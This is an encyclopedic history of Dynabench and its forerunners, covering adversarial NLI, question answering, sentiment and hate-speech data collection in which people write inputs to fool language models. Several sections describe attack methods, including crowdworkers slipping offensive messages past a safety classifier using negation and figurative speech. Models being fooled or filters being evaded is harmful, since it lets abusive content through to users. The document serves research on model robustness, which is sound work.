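# The origins of Dynabench and its 2020 launch at Facebook AI Research

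## The benchmark problem and the experiments that led to Dynabench

Dynabench is a web platform where people try to write text that a language model will get wrong. If the model fails and other people confirm that the mistake is the model's and not the writer's, the example can be used to test and train later models. Facebook AI Research, the laboratory of the company now called Meta, launched the platform on September 24, 2020. Douwe Kiela, a research scientist there, led the project. He and his colleagues meant it as an alternative to static benchmarks, the usual way of measuring progress in AI.

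A static benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Research groups run their models on the same questions, count the correct answers and compare scores, usually on a public leaderboard. Most language benchmarks also come with a larger training set, written by the same kind of people under the same instructions as the test questions. Static benchmarks make models easy to compare, and Dynabench's own designers credit them with much of the field's progress. But a high score shows only that a model can handle questions of that kind, and by 2020 many researchers in natural language processing doubted that the scores were as meaningful as they seemed.

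### Saturation and shortcuts

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high on it, often above the human baseline, that it no longer distinguishes between them. In *Introducing Dynabench* (Meta AI, 2020), the blog post that announced the platform, Facebook wrote that models took about 18 years to reach human level on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, about six years on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and about one year on GLUE, a suite of nine language tasks. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had given about 15 years for MNIST and 7 for ImageNet, so the exact figures depend on which result one accepts as human level. In both accounts, models reached human level faster on newer benchmarks.

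*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) notes that the creators of the GLUE benchmark had thought it beyond the methods of the time. According to *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), the best average score rose from 70.0 at GLUE's launch to 83.9 by May 24, 2019, while people hired to take the same tests averaged 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) then reported that models had outscored non-expert humans on GLUE, which was little more than a year old, and introduced a harder set of tests. By early 2021, a Microsoft model led the SuperGLUE leaderboard with 90.3, above the human baseline of 89.8, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

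"Human level" is a modest standard in these comparisons. Nangia and Bowman's participants were non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. The baseline is also an average across tasks, so a model can pass it while still doing worse than people on some of them. Rapid saturation therefore shows that the tests had stopped being useful for ranking models, but not that the models understood language as people do.

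There was also direct evidence of shortcuts. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise, or context) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) was a standard benchmark for this task. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises, which the task requires. The classifier chose the right label 67% of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34%, according to figures in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020).

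The explanation lay in how people had written the sentences. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one writer produced a contradiction by stating that she was *not* taking money for them. If enough writers use "not" to create contradictions, a program can predict the label from that word. Gururangan and colleagues called such accidental patterns annotation artifacts. Tests about pictures had them too. Nie and colleagues noted that in an early visual question answering dataset, "2" was the correct answer to 39% of the questions that began with "how many", so a program could do well without using the image.

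The best models scored above 90% on SNLI, well above what models could reach using the hypothesis alone, so these findings don't prove that they relied only on artifacts. But the benchmark could not measure how much of their score came from skill rather than artifacts.

### Setting people against models

If a model relies on shortcuts, a person who guesses them should be able to write questions on which it fails. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) adapted a computer security contest based on this idea into *Build It Break It, The Language Edition*, described in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*. "Builders" supplied systems that judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. "Breakers" slightly altered a real sentence, hoping the system would get one version right and the other wrong. A breaker might pair "I love this movie!" with "I'm mad for this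 movie!", since a crude system would treat "mad" as negative. Between 24% and 29% of the pairs broke each of the six systems. The organisers also found some of the breakers' labels questionable and recommended that outsiders check them in future, which became central to Facebook's later work.

Kiela co-authored a rather different experiment from the same month. In *Mastering the Dungeon*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, to teach a virtual dragon to follow commands in a text adventure game. In each of five rounds, 30 workers wrote examples, and a separate model learned from each worker's set. The workers whose models did best on everyone else's examples won a bonus, and the researchers then pooled all the data for the next round. They named the procedure Mechanical Turker Descent. When each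 worker wrote ten examples a round, the resulting model carried out 40.2% of test commands correctly, compared with 33.4% for a model trained on data collected in the ordinary way for the same total pay. The workers were teaching the model rather than attacking it, but they could see whether the current model already handled an example. Without that feedback, the score fell slightly, as expected, to 38.6%.

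For *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) asked expert question writers for Quizbowl, a trivia competition, to write questions that would fool a model. As a writer typed, the screen displayed the model's five best guesses and highlighted the words that had most influenced it. Someone writing about Brahms might notice that an archivist's name gave the answer away, describe his job instead, and see the model's guess change to Chopin. The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. Skilled players answered a sample of them about as accurately as standard questions, while the accuracy of a neural model the writers had not targeted fell from 54.1% to 32.4% on the first batch. However, questions written against a second neural model had little effect on the accuracy of the project's search-based system, which suggests that some adversarial questions reflect the quirks of one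 model more than the limits of the technology.

Facebook's researchers then added repeated retraining. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which crowdworkers tried to slip offensive messages past a classifier. After each of three rounds of 1,000 messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on the successful attacks and had the workers attack the new version. Workers nearly stopped using swear words and turned to negation and figurative speech. The researchers measured performance with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On attacks from all rounds, the final classifier scored 67.6 out of 100, while a classifier trained on the same number of messages collected in the ordinary way scored 41.8. This comparison somewhat favours the final classifier, since its training data and the test attacks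 came from the same process. On an older set of Wikipedia comments, it scored 78.0, below the original classifier's 83.3.

### Adversarial NLI

The most direct prototype for Dynabench was Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which Yixin Nie of UNC-Chapel Hill built with Kiela, Adina Williams and others at Facebook. In a single procedure, people tried to fool a live model, other people checked their examples, and the model was retrained. Facebook later called this procedure dynamic adversarial data collection.

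The crowdworker saw a short passage and a target label, which specified whether the hypothesis they wrote should be "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither, given the passage. After submitting the hypothesis, the worker saw the probability that the model under attack assigned to each label. If the model chose the wrong label, the worker explained why it might have failed and moved on. Otherwise the worker tried again, up to five times per passage in the first round and ten times in later rounds.

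When the model's prediction differed from the writer's label, the writer could be the one in error, so two other workers labelled the pair before it counted as fooling the model. If both agreed with the writer, the researchers accepted the example. If they split, a third worker decided. The researchers discarded examples on which the writer and the checkers could not agree. Writers earned a bonus for each example confirmed to have fooled the model.

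In one example from the first round, the passage listed the media outlets that Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican journalist and newspaper editor, had worked for "prior to his assassination". The target label was entailment, so the writer needed a sentence that had to be true given the passage, and wrote "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." The sentence follows if "laid waste to" is read loosely as "killed". The model answered "neutral", meaning that the passage neither established the sentence nor ruled it out. The writer guessed that the model had not recognised "laid waste". Both checkers chose entailment, and the pair became a verified model error.

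The checkers sometimes disagreed. In the second round, a writer used a passage contrasting melee weapons with ranged ones and wrote, as an intended contradiction, that melee weapons are good for both kinds of combat. The model labeled this statement true. One checker called it a contradiction, another called it neutral, and the third sided with the writer.

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger target model on the new data. The table shows Nie and colleagues' set-up and results. BERT and RoBERTa are language models that learn from large amounts of ordinary text before training on a specific task, and RoBERTa is the stronger of the two. The last column is the validated model error rate, which is the number of confirmed errors divided by the number of examples workers wrote.

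| Round | Target model | Source of passages | Mean attempts per passage | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large, trained on SNLI and a similar corpus, MultiNLI | Wikipedia | 3.4 | 18.3% |
| 2 | A group of RoBERTa models, with fact-checking data and round 1 added to the training | Wikipedia | 6.4 | 8.1% |
| 3 | A group of RoBERTa models, with round 2 added | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts, how-to guides and passages from an older inference test | 6.4 | 8.6% |

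In rounds 2 and 3, the system picked a model from the group at random for each turn so that workers could not exploit one model's quirks. The rate rose slightly in round 3, when the texts were more varied, but on Wikipedia passages alone it kept falling, to 6.9%. Nie and colleagues took the decline as a sign that the models had improved, assuming that the workers stayed equally good and the passages equally hard. The comparison with round 1 is imperfect because the higher limit on attempts meant that more failed attempts on difficult passages were counted. Still, people without special training could fool the best available models about once in twelve tries.

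The ANLI test sets were much harder for models than earlier ones. A RoBERTa model trained on all the available data scored 92.6% on SNLI, but 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three ANLI rounds, where chance is 33%. The researchers built the test sets only from examples that had fooled a target model, so that model and its close relatives scored low partly because of how the examples were chosen. XLNet, which had not been a target, did a little better than RoBERTa on rounds 2 and 3. Kiela told the linguist Christopher Potts in Stanford's *Podcast episode: Douwe Kiela* (2022) that the team selected the test examples this way to show how far the field was from solving such problems, as "a bit of a reality check".

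ANLI worked well as training data. When the researchers replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI training set with an equal amount of ANLI data, RoBERTa's accuracy on round 1 development examples rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, and its SNLI score barely changed. ANLI was less successful at eliminating artifacts. A RoBERTa model given only the hypotheses scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, within about three points of the model that was also given the passages. Nie and colleagues concluded that the questions were so hard that having the passage hardly helped. They also acknowledged that some bias remains in how people phrase hypotheses, which raised the hypothesis-only model's accuracy above chance.

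GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, provided an independent test because no ANLI worker had written examples to fool it. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues tested it without training it on the task, giving it at most a few dozen solved examples in the prompt. The smaller versions scored at chance. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) reports that the largest version scored 35.4% on round 2 without examples and 34.0% with 50. On round 3, it scored 34.5% without examples and 40.2% with 50.

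Meta AI wrote in the launch post that GPT-3 "did not perform better than chance" on ANLI. That is roughly right for three of the four results, but the other, 40.2%, is almost seven points above chance. Brown and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 1.2 and described the 40.2% as closing almost half the gap between chance and the best result then known. Kiela and colleagues later used the more accurate phrase "barely above random". GPT-3's low scores were still striking for a model of that size, though they don't show how much of the difficulty came from adversarial writing and how much from GPT-3's general difficulty with inference questions.

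### Beat the AI

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), from University College London, applied the same idea to reading comprehension. It started from SQuAD, a benchmark in which a model answers a question by picking out a span of words from a Wikipedia passage. In the new study, a worker wrote a question and highlighted the correct answer, and the model then gave its own.

Judging whether the model had failed was harder than in NLI, because two differently worded answers can both be acceptable. The researchers measured word overlap with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that appear in the human's answer and the share of the human's words that appear in the model's answer. A score above 40% counted as a win for the model, so the worker had to find a question that scored 40% or less. If the human highlights "New York" and the model answers "New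 York City", two of the model's three words match and both of the human's do, so the score is 80% and the model wins.

The team ran the exercise separately against three target models and collected 12,000 questions with each. Workers beat BiDAF, an older neural network, on 59.4% of attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%. Questions written against stronger models were also harder for people. When other workers answered them, their F1 score fell from 78.5 on the questions written against BiDAF to 73.7 on those written against RoBERTa. Unlike in the Quizbowl experiment, some of the added difficulty therefore affected people as well as models.

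Another weakness was that some of the questions workers found had fooled the models only because of chance in a single training run. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT and RoBERTa on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The new copies answered 19% and 16% of the test questions exactly right. The originals had answered none, because the test contained only questions they had got wrong.

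Training on adversarial questions might make a model worse at ordinary ones. To test this, the researchers trained RoBERTa separately on 10,000 questions from each source and tested it on ordinary SQuAD questions. It scored 82.8 F1 with ordinary training questions, 80.0 with training questions written against BiDAF, 75.1 with those written against BERT, and 72.1 with those written against RoBERTa itself. The stronger the target model, the greater the loss. The loss disappeared when the researchers added the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set. The score on ordinary questions stayed between 86 and 87 whichever set they added, and performance on the adversarial questions still improved. The result supports using adversarial data to supplement ordinary data rather than replace it.

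Data written against a weak model also kept much of its value for training a stronger one. On questions written against RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model scored 39.9 after training on the BiDAF set and 41.0 after training on questions written against RoBERTa. However, the BiDAF set quickly became less useful as a test, and RoBERTa could already come within a few points of the human score on it. A fixed adversarial dataset can saturate like any other, which is the argument for collecting data in rounds.

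### From prototypes to a platform

Kiela has given no known first-hand account of how the project began. In the Stanford interview he said that Dynabench was heavily inspired by the hope behind ANLI, that testing a model adversarially would also yield the data to improve it, but he did not say who proposed a platform or when. The notes to another interview, NLP Highlights' *Dynamic Benchmarking, with Douwe Kiela* (2021), mention the method and its caveats but not its beginnings. The idea itself is better documented. Nie and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their procedure could run indefinitely as a moving target, and on July 3, 2020, in a post about ANLI, Meta AI (2020) urged the research community to replace static benchmarks with ones that have current models in the loop.

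When the platform opened that September, Meta AI named all six of these projects as forerunners. It presented Dynabench's large scale, many tasks and single platform as new. Large datasets were not very new, since ANLI already had about 163,000 training examples, and Dynabench opened with four tasks. The single platform was the larger change, because the earlier teams had each built their own set-up around one or two tasks, and a group that wanted to try the method on another task had to build one too.

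## The launch of September 2020: the platform, its partners and its funding

On September 24, 2020, Facebook opened the Dynabench website and published a blog post explaining it. Anyone could try to fool a language model on one of four tasks in English: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) and hate speech detection. According to the post, Facebook started with language because benchmarks were saturating fastest there. It picked these four tasks because researchers knew them, had clear ways to score them and could see practical uses for them.

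Facebook claimed that the platform "radically rethinks AI benchmarking", but also called it "in essence a scientific experiment" to see whether researchers could measure AI systems better and make faster progress. In the website's FAQ, quoted by the online education company DeepLearning.AI in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, the answer to "Will this actually work?" was "Good question! We won't know until we try." Facebook did not specify in the post how anyone would measure "faster progress", so the experiment had no agreed test of success.

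### The proposed measure and the promises

Facebook wanted the field to judge models by "model error rate when interacting with people" rather than by their scores on static benchmarks. Dynabench measured this as the validated model error rate, which was also used in ANLI.

Kiela and colleagues argued for this measure more fully in their 2021 paper. When the test questions come from the same source as the training data, accuracy measures how a model does in the average case. They considered the worst case more interesting, because a model in a critical system has to cope with whatever people type into it. This is a good reason to test models adversarially, but it does not quite support Facebook's further claim that the measure would better reflect how models perform when they interact with people. Most people who use a language model are not trying to make it fail, and a model that does badly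 against determined attackers may still serve them well. The two kinds of performance are closer in a task like hate speech detection, where some users try to get past the filter.

Facebook explained the idea with an analogy to an oral exam. A student might do well on a written exam by memorising facts, but in an oral exam the student has to answer probing questions that nobody could have prepared for. Like an oral examiner, a person who finds one weakness in a model can immediately look for more of the same kind. But marks from oral exams are harder to compare, because examiners differ in skill and no two students get the same questions. Kiela and colleagues warned that error rates on different Dynabench tasks were likewise not necessarily comparable, because the interfaces and target models differed. They thought the difficulty of comparing results on a changing benchmark was probably the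 main obstacle to its adoption. They replied that machine translation researchers already lived with this problem, since WMT, a translation competition, issues new tests every year and nobody expects a score from 2014 to be comparable with one from 2016.

In the launch post, Facebook claimed that the process "cannot saturate". Once new models could handle most of the examples that had fooled the old ones, people would look for weaknesses in the new models. Researchers would also no longer have to guess how hard to make a new benchmark, since one that is too easy soon becomes outdated and every model fails one that is too hard.

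The promise of a benchmark that cannot saturate applies only to the process, since each released dataset still can. Even the process would saturate if people could no longer find mistakes, because every good model would then have an error rate near zero and the measure would stop separating them. The promise therefore depends on people continuing to find errors at a cost someone is willing to pay.

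Facebook also promised that the process "will be less prone to bias and artifacts". Its example was the visual question answering dataset in which "2" was so often the right answer. If a model had learned to answer "2" to every question about quantity, annotators would notice and write questions with other answers. After training on those questions, the model would stop defaulting to "2", and the annotators would move on to another weakness. This should work for patterns that annotators can spot and exploit, but it is less clear that it would remove patterns they introduce through their own phrasing, some of which had survived in ANLI. *Dynaboard* (2021), a Facebook AI post from the following May, was more cautious, saying that dynamic benchmarks "may be less prone to bias and artifacts", though it still maintained that they "won't saturate".

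### How an example passed through the platform

A user began by choosing a task. For sentiment analysis, the example in the launch post is a favourable restaurant review that opens with "The tacos are to die for!" The reviewer then complains that it "stinks" not to be able to go back soon. A person understands that the reviewer loved the food, but a model might classify the review as negative because of its negative words.

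The model returned a probability for each possible label almost immediately, so users could adjust their next attempt to what they had just seen. The website got these predictions by sending each sentence to TorchServe, software that runs models built with PyTorch, Facebook's machine learning framework, on remote servers. Facebook suggested that users try to fool the model by drawing its attention to the wrong word or alluding to facts about the world that it had no access to.

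Users could then inspect the model's answer with Captum, a PyTorch library for interpreting models, which estimated how much each word or part of a word had contributed to the prediction. It used integrated gradients, a method that moves in small steps from a neutral input to the real sentence and adds up each part's effect on the model's output along the way. With the taco review, a user could check whether "stinks" had pushed the model towards "negative". These estimates show which words mattered but not how the model combined them, so they can suggest why the model made a mistake but not prove it.

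The platform also let users record why their label was correct and why they thought the model had got it wrong. If the model had answered correctly, they could explain why it might have been fooled.

The taco review was only an illustration, and Facebook did not report how a model had classified it. Staff at DeepLearning.AI fooled the sentiment model with "People who say this pizza is delicious are wonderfully deluded", which it classified as positive.

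Facebook told VentureBeat (2020) that other annotators would validate every example, and that the platform would discard an example if they disagreed with the writer's label. They could also flag examples that were offensive or had other problems. An expert would then review these, and Facebook had hired a linguist for this work. Kiela and colleagues (2021) described a slightly narrower rule, in which people checked every example that had fooled a model but checked the others only on some tasks.

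Discarding disputed examples removes ambiguous reviews, which real customers often write. The taco review, for example, would have been dropped if some checkers had read it as mixed. The resulting dataset leans towards sentences that are hard for models but clear to people, which is useful for finding the models' errors but makes the data less like ordinary language.

Facebook planned to remove the contributors' identities from the examples and periodically release them to other researchers, who could use them to test models and train better ones. The people running a task would then choose one or more stronger models as targets and begin a new round.

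Volunteers did all this through the website. Paid workers connected to the same underlying system through Mephisto, a Facebook tool for running crowdsourcing projects. Meta AI's *Request for Proposals* for research on Mephisto described good crowdsourcing practice as often "tribal knowledge" that each laboratory had to rediscover. Mephisto was meant to put that knowledge into shared software, and Dynabench applied the same reasoning to adversarial data collection.

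### The people and institutions behind it

Kiela led the project and wrote the launch post with Adina Williams, who had worked with him on ANLI. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook's Dynabench tool fools neural networks to advance AI research* and VentureBeat both credited the post to Kiela and Williams on the day it was published, although a later copy lists only Williams. Williams had completed a doctorate in linguistics at New York University in 2018. Kiela worked on language and on systems that combine it with other kinds of input, according to *Dynabench Working Group*, a page from MLCommons, which later took over the platform. The page lists both of them as chairs of the group.

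Choosing a linguist fit the project's aims. Kiela and colleagues wanted to put expert linguists "center stage" because ordinary crowdworkers were finding it harder to fool the newest models. They expected linguists to fool the models much more often, at least at first.

Facebook's post named three university partners, UNC-Chapel Hill, University College London (UCL) and Stanford, and said that each partner would be the "owner" of a task. VentureBeat described their job as identifying, developing and maintaining the tasks. UNC and UCL were natural choices, since researchers there had worked on ANLI and *Beat the AI*. There were four tasks, each with its own owner, and the post's list, introduced with the word "including", left out the group responsible for hate speech detection. A year later, Facebook AI (2021) credited that task to researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London, the University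 of Sheffield and Simon Fraser University.

The 2021 paper lists more institutions than the launch post. Its 19 authors came from Facebook, the three universities named at the launch, the Alan Turing Institute, Simon Fraser, Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins. The last four, which the launch post had not named, had one author each. Eight authors had a Facebook affiliation, including Sebastian Riedel, who also belonged to UCL. These affiliations show where the authors worked and are not evidence that Carnegie Mellon or Johns Hopkins was a formal partner in the project.

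### Who paid for it

In its launch post, Facebook promised to fund annotation by crowdworkers, experts or both, but did not name a sum. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that anyone could volunteer and that the company would add paid annotators, especially for tasks that needed expertise. Facebook would "fairly compensate" them and pay a bonus for examples that fooled the model. The bonus encouraged annotators to work on difficult examples, but it also gave them a reason to submit ambiguous ones, which was another reason the checks by other people mattered.

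Adversarial annotation is expensive because many attempts fail to fool the model, and other people must check the ones that succeed. Kiela and colleagues reported that each validated example had cost about $0.50 to collect and check in SNLI, $0.64 in MultiNLI and nearly $1.00 in ANLI, and they expected the cost to rise as models improved. They hoped that adversarial examples would be more valuable to researchers and that the resulting benchmarks might last longer. They also hoped that some enthusiasts would contribute for a high place on a leaderboard of users, and were working on badges and other game-like features.

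The 2021 paper acknowledges grants to individual researchers, but it does not identify any of the funders as a backer of Dynabench itself. Nie and Mohit Bansal of UNC had support from two American military funders, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Office of Naval Research. Zeerak Waseem of Simon Fraser had support from a Canadian research chair programme and a joint British and Canadian AI initiative. Christopher Potts of Stanford had grants from Facebook, Google and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Facebook therefore ran the platform and also helped fund one of its academic partners.

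Facebook, by then renamed Meta, later offered funding to outside researchers who wanted to use the platform. Meta AI's *Request for Proposals* for Dynabench, which closed on March 23, 2022, offered university faculty four to eight awards of $15,000 to $55,000 each, or at most $440,000 in total.

### What was missing at the launch

Dynabench launched with only its four official tasks, but Facebook planned to let anyone create a task and find annotators for it. All four tasks were in English and used only text. Facebook hoped to add other languages and other kinds of material, such as images. The platform also had no tools for reducing social bias in models, but Facebook told VentureBeat that a future version might include some as research progressed.

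The four tasks also left out text generation. In each, the model chose a label or picked out a passage, so it was fairly easy to decide whether it had made a mistake. Kiela and colleagues acknowledged that mistakes are harder to identify when a model writes a summary or a reply, because many answers can be acceptable. One solution they suggested was to ask the annotator whether the answer was good enough.

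Dynaboard, which scored uploaded models on accuracy, speed, memory use, robustness and fairness, launched on May 24, 2021. Dynatask, which let researchers create their own language tasks, launched on September 24, 2021, exactly a year after Dynabench. Researchers still had to fill in a request form and wait for approval. By then, Facebook AI reported, the platform had also gained a task with questions about images and translation tasks for languages with little available data. The plan to expand was partly fulfilled within a year, but in early 2022 Meta was still asking for proposals beyond English and beyond language tasks.

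MLCommons, the engineering consortium that runs the MLPerf benchmarks for AI hardware and software, appears to have taken over Dynabench between June and September 2022. The announcement is undated, but it appears in the consortium's news list between the results covered in insideHPC's *MLPerf Results Highlight More Capable ML Training* (2022) and those covered in insideHPC's *MLCommons* (2022).

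Facebook launched Dynabench on September 24, 2020, not in 2018 as MLCommons wrote in that announcement. Facebook's post carries the 2020 date, VentureBeat and SiliconANGLE reported the launch as that day's news, and Facebook celebrated the first anniversary on September 24, 2021. In *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, which announced a talk for November 5, 2020, Kiela (2020) also called the platform "recently launched". The error may have come from the history of MLPerf, which began in 2018 and which MLCommons described further down in its announcement.

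## The four initial tasks: inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech

The launch post gave practical reasons for choosing the first four tasks. Kiela and colleagues added in 2021 that the tasks were a fair cross-section of the field. Natural language inference and question answering were standard tests of language understanding. Some people treated sentiment analysis as solved, sometimes with harmful results, and the team wanted to show that it was not. They chose hate speech detection because hate speech hurts people and models were still bad at recognising it.

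Each task's owner chose the texts and target models and decided when to start a new round. A year after the launch, Facebook AI named the researchers behind each of the four tasks.

### Natural language inference

The owners of the inference task were Yixin Nie and Mohit Bansal of UNC-Chapel Hill. The three rounds of ANLI became the task's first three rounds on Dynabench, and a fourth began with the launch.

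The fourth round took its passages from a more varied set of Wikipedia's "featured articles", the ones its editors consider the best. In rounds 2 and 3, workers had written examples to fool several copies of RoBERTa that differed only in their random starting values. Nie and colleagues found that RoBERTa models trained on the same data as these targets scored 19.3% on the round 2 test and 20.4% on the round 3 test, well below chance. Workers had therefore found flaws common to that kind of model. In the fourth round they faced two models with different architectures, so the data was less likely to reflect the flaws of only one design.

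Writers also gave two separate explanations, one of why their label was correct and one of why the model might have got it wrong. In ANLI, a single comment could contain both. One round 3 passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The passage entails the hypothesis that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, but the model answered "neutral". The writer explained that people who chant a name must think they know it, then guessed that the model had treated the statement as ambiguous because of the word "believed". A future model could learn to give the first kind of explanation, but the second was a guess about the model's workings that the writer had no way to check.

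Kiela and colleagues hoped that separating the two would lead to models that could explain their answers better. They did not report separate results for the fourth round, which was still under way when they wrote their 2021 paper.

### Question answering

The question answering task kept the format of SQuAD, in which the answer is a span of the passage. Max Bartolo, Pontus Stenetorp and Sebastian Riedel of University College London owned the task, and the questions from *Beat the AI* became its first round.

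The target in the second round was a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD and the 30,000 first-round questions, which people had written to fool models. Annotators therefore had to find weaknesses that this training had not removed. Kiela and colleagues acknowledged that the task was still narrow and planned to add questions with no answer in the passage, yes/no questions, longer passages and answers made up of several separate spans.

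*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), from UCL and Facebook, reports a related Dynabench experiment that compared four RoBERTa models to test how much the extra training had helped. One model was trained only on SQuAD. Another was also trained on the adversarial questions, like the second-round target. The other two were first trained on computer-generated questions.

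A program picked out likely answers in Wikipedia passages, and a language model wrote a question for each. Six question-answering models then tried to answer it. If at least five gave the intended answer, the researchers kept the question and its answer. If fewer did but at least two models agreed on an answer, the researchers used that answer instead. They discarded the question if no two models agreed.

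The researchers randomly assigned each crowdworker to one of the four models without saying which. Workers earned $0.20 for each question and another $0.50 for each confirmed error, and could write at most 50 questions. An expert checked every question that appeared to have fooled a model. The researchers calculated an error rate for each worker and averaged the rates, so that a few prolific workers could not dominate the result.

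| Training data | F1 on the earlier questions written against RoBERTa | Error rate with live annotators |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and adversarial questions | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same, plus about 315,000 computer-written questions | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| The same, plus another 1.5 million from other Wikipedia passages | 57.8 | 12.3% |

Adding the human-written adversarial questions doubled the score on the fixed test but lowered the live error rate by only about three percentage points. Adding the first set of computer-written questions raised the fixed score by only five points but halved the live error rate. This supports Dynabench's premise that a live test can reveal something a fixed one misses. However, the live test used only one trained copy of each model, so some of the differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

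### Sentiment analysis

In the sentiment task, a model classifies a sentence by whether its author expresses a positive opinion, a negative opinion or neither. Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts of Stanford owned the task. *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reported the first two rounds of data.

The "neutral" label was included so that a model would not have to treat every sentence as an opinion. Older datasets often took their neutral examples from three-star reviews, which may contain praise and complaints that balance out. The researchers asked crowdworkers to relabel part of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. Of 229 sentences originally labeled neutral, a majority of workers judged only 44 to be neutral and 121 to be clearly positive or negative. The workers considered most of the others mixed or could not agree on them. Inaccurate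 labels therefore partly explained low scores on the old neutral category.

The first round used sentences from Yelp, a site where customers review businesses, that nobody had written to fool a model. The researchers trained a RoBERTa model on existing reviews and used it to find difficult sentences. For half of the selection, they chose sentences from one-star reviews that the model classified as positive and sentences from five-star reviews that it classified as negative. Five workers labelled each sentence, and a label needed at least three votes. This round produced 101,659 sentences. The researchers used them to train a second RoBERTa model, which people then tried to fool on Dynabench.

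In the second round, crowdworkers tried to fool this model. One wrote "This concept is really cool in name only." The model classified it as positive, but three of the five people who checked it called it negative.

Potts and colleagues compared two ways of getting such sentences. Some workers edited a real sentence from a review, while others wrote from scratch. The edited sentences were longer, used a wider vocabulary and resembled real reviews more closely. Most workers who edited either changed the original slightly or rewrote most of it. Those who wrote from scratch tended to find a trick and repeat it. Dozens of their sentences attributed an opinion to someone else and then denied it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". A repeated trick can become a new annotation artifact, so the researchers switched entirely to editing and kept the sentences written from scratch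 out of the test set.

The second round added 19,975 sentences, for a total of 121,634. Workers fooled the model about 19% of the time. Potts and colleagues suggested that the model was hard to fool and that some workers had misunderstood the goal. Many workers also wrote sentences with mixed sentiment, a label that checkers could assign but the model could not.

The table gives F1 scores on the test sets, averaged over the three labels.

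| Test set | First model | Second model (the target on Dynabench) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, from Yelp | 33.3 | 81.4 | 88.0 |
| Round 2, from Dynabench | 56.8 | 33.3 | 90.0 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 72.2 | 72.7 | not measured |
| Older Yelp test | 79.7 | 73.1 | not measured |
| Older Amazon test | 76.6 | 72.5 | not measured |

The two scores of 33.3 follow from the test design, because the researchers selected sentences on which the model under attack would score no better than chance. The first model's 56.8 on round 2 is more informative, since nobody had written those sentences to fool it. That score is far below the conservative human estimate of 90.0 and supports the claim that sentiment analysis was not solved. The sentences may have been unusually hard for the first model, though, because it was closely related to the model they were written to fool.

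The second model did much better on round 1 but worse on the older Yelp and Amazon tests. Potts and colleagues expected some decline because "neutral" had a different meaning in their new data.

### Hate speech detection

In the fourth task, hate speech detection, a model decides whether a statement is hateful. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) defined hate as abuse directed at people for characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. The task's owners were Bertie Vidgen, of the Alan Turing Institute, and Zeerak Waseem Talat, of the University of Sheffield and Simon Fraser University.

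The first target was a RoBERTa model trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 existing datasets, with 22% of the entries labelled hateful or toxic. After each round, the researchers added the latest entries to the training data and trained a new model.

Vidgen and colleagues used trained annotators because crowdworkers often lack the knowledge and time to judge hate speech well. They hired 20 people, ten for the full 12 weeks and ten for the final four. Two experts in online hate supervised them, and the team followed guidance on protecting the wellbeing of people who work with hateful material.

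The annotators worked in four rounds of about 10,000 entries each. At first they wrote whatever they thought would fool the model. The researchers then gave them lists of known weak points, such as hateful statements made with positive words, and harmless ones that contain swearing or mention a minority group. Counter-speech, in which someone objects to a hateful remark, fooled the model 70% of the time, compared with 5% for harmless statements written without any particular strategy. Later, annotators looked for real posts online as inspiration and changed each one substantially before entering it.

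From the second round on, about half of the entries were minimal edits that reversed the label of an existing entry. An annotator might turn an attack on an ethnic group into a complaint about the local council, or insert "not" into a claim that a religious group is a threat. Since the two versions share most of their words, a model that relies on a few suspicious words will probably misclassify one of them. The annotators wrote these edits without seeing the model's predictions, so this part of the dataset was not adversarial in the usual Dynabench sense.

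Some annotators wrote a sentence attributing a bad quality to one group and then reused it for many other groups. This covered more groups and repeatedly exploited the same weakness, but it made the data repetitive. The researchers banned such templates in the next round. The entries then became longer and more realistic, and people agreed less about whether they were hateful.

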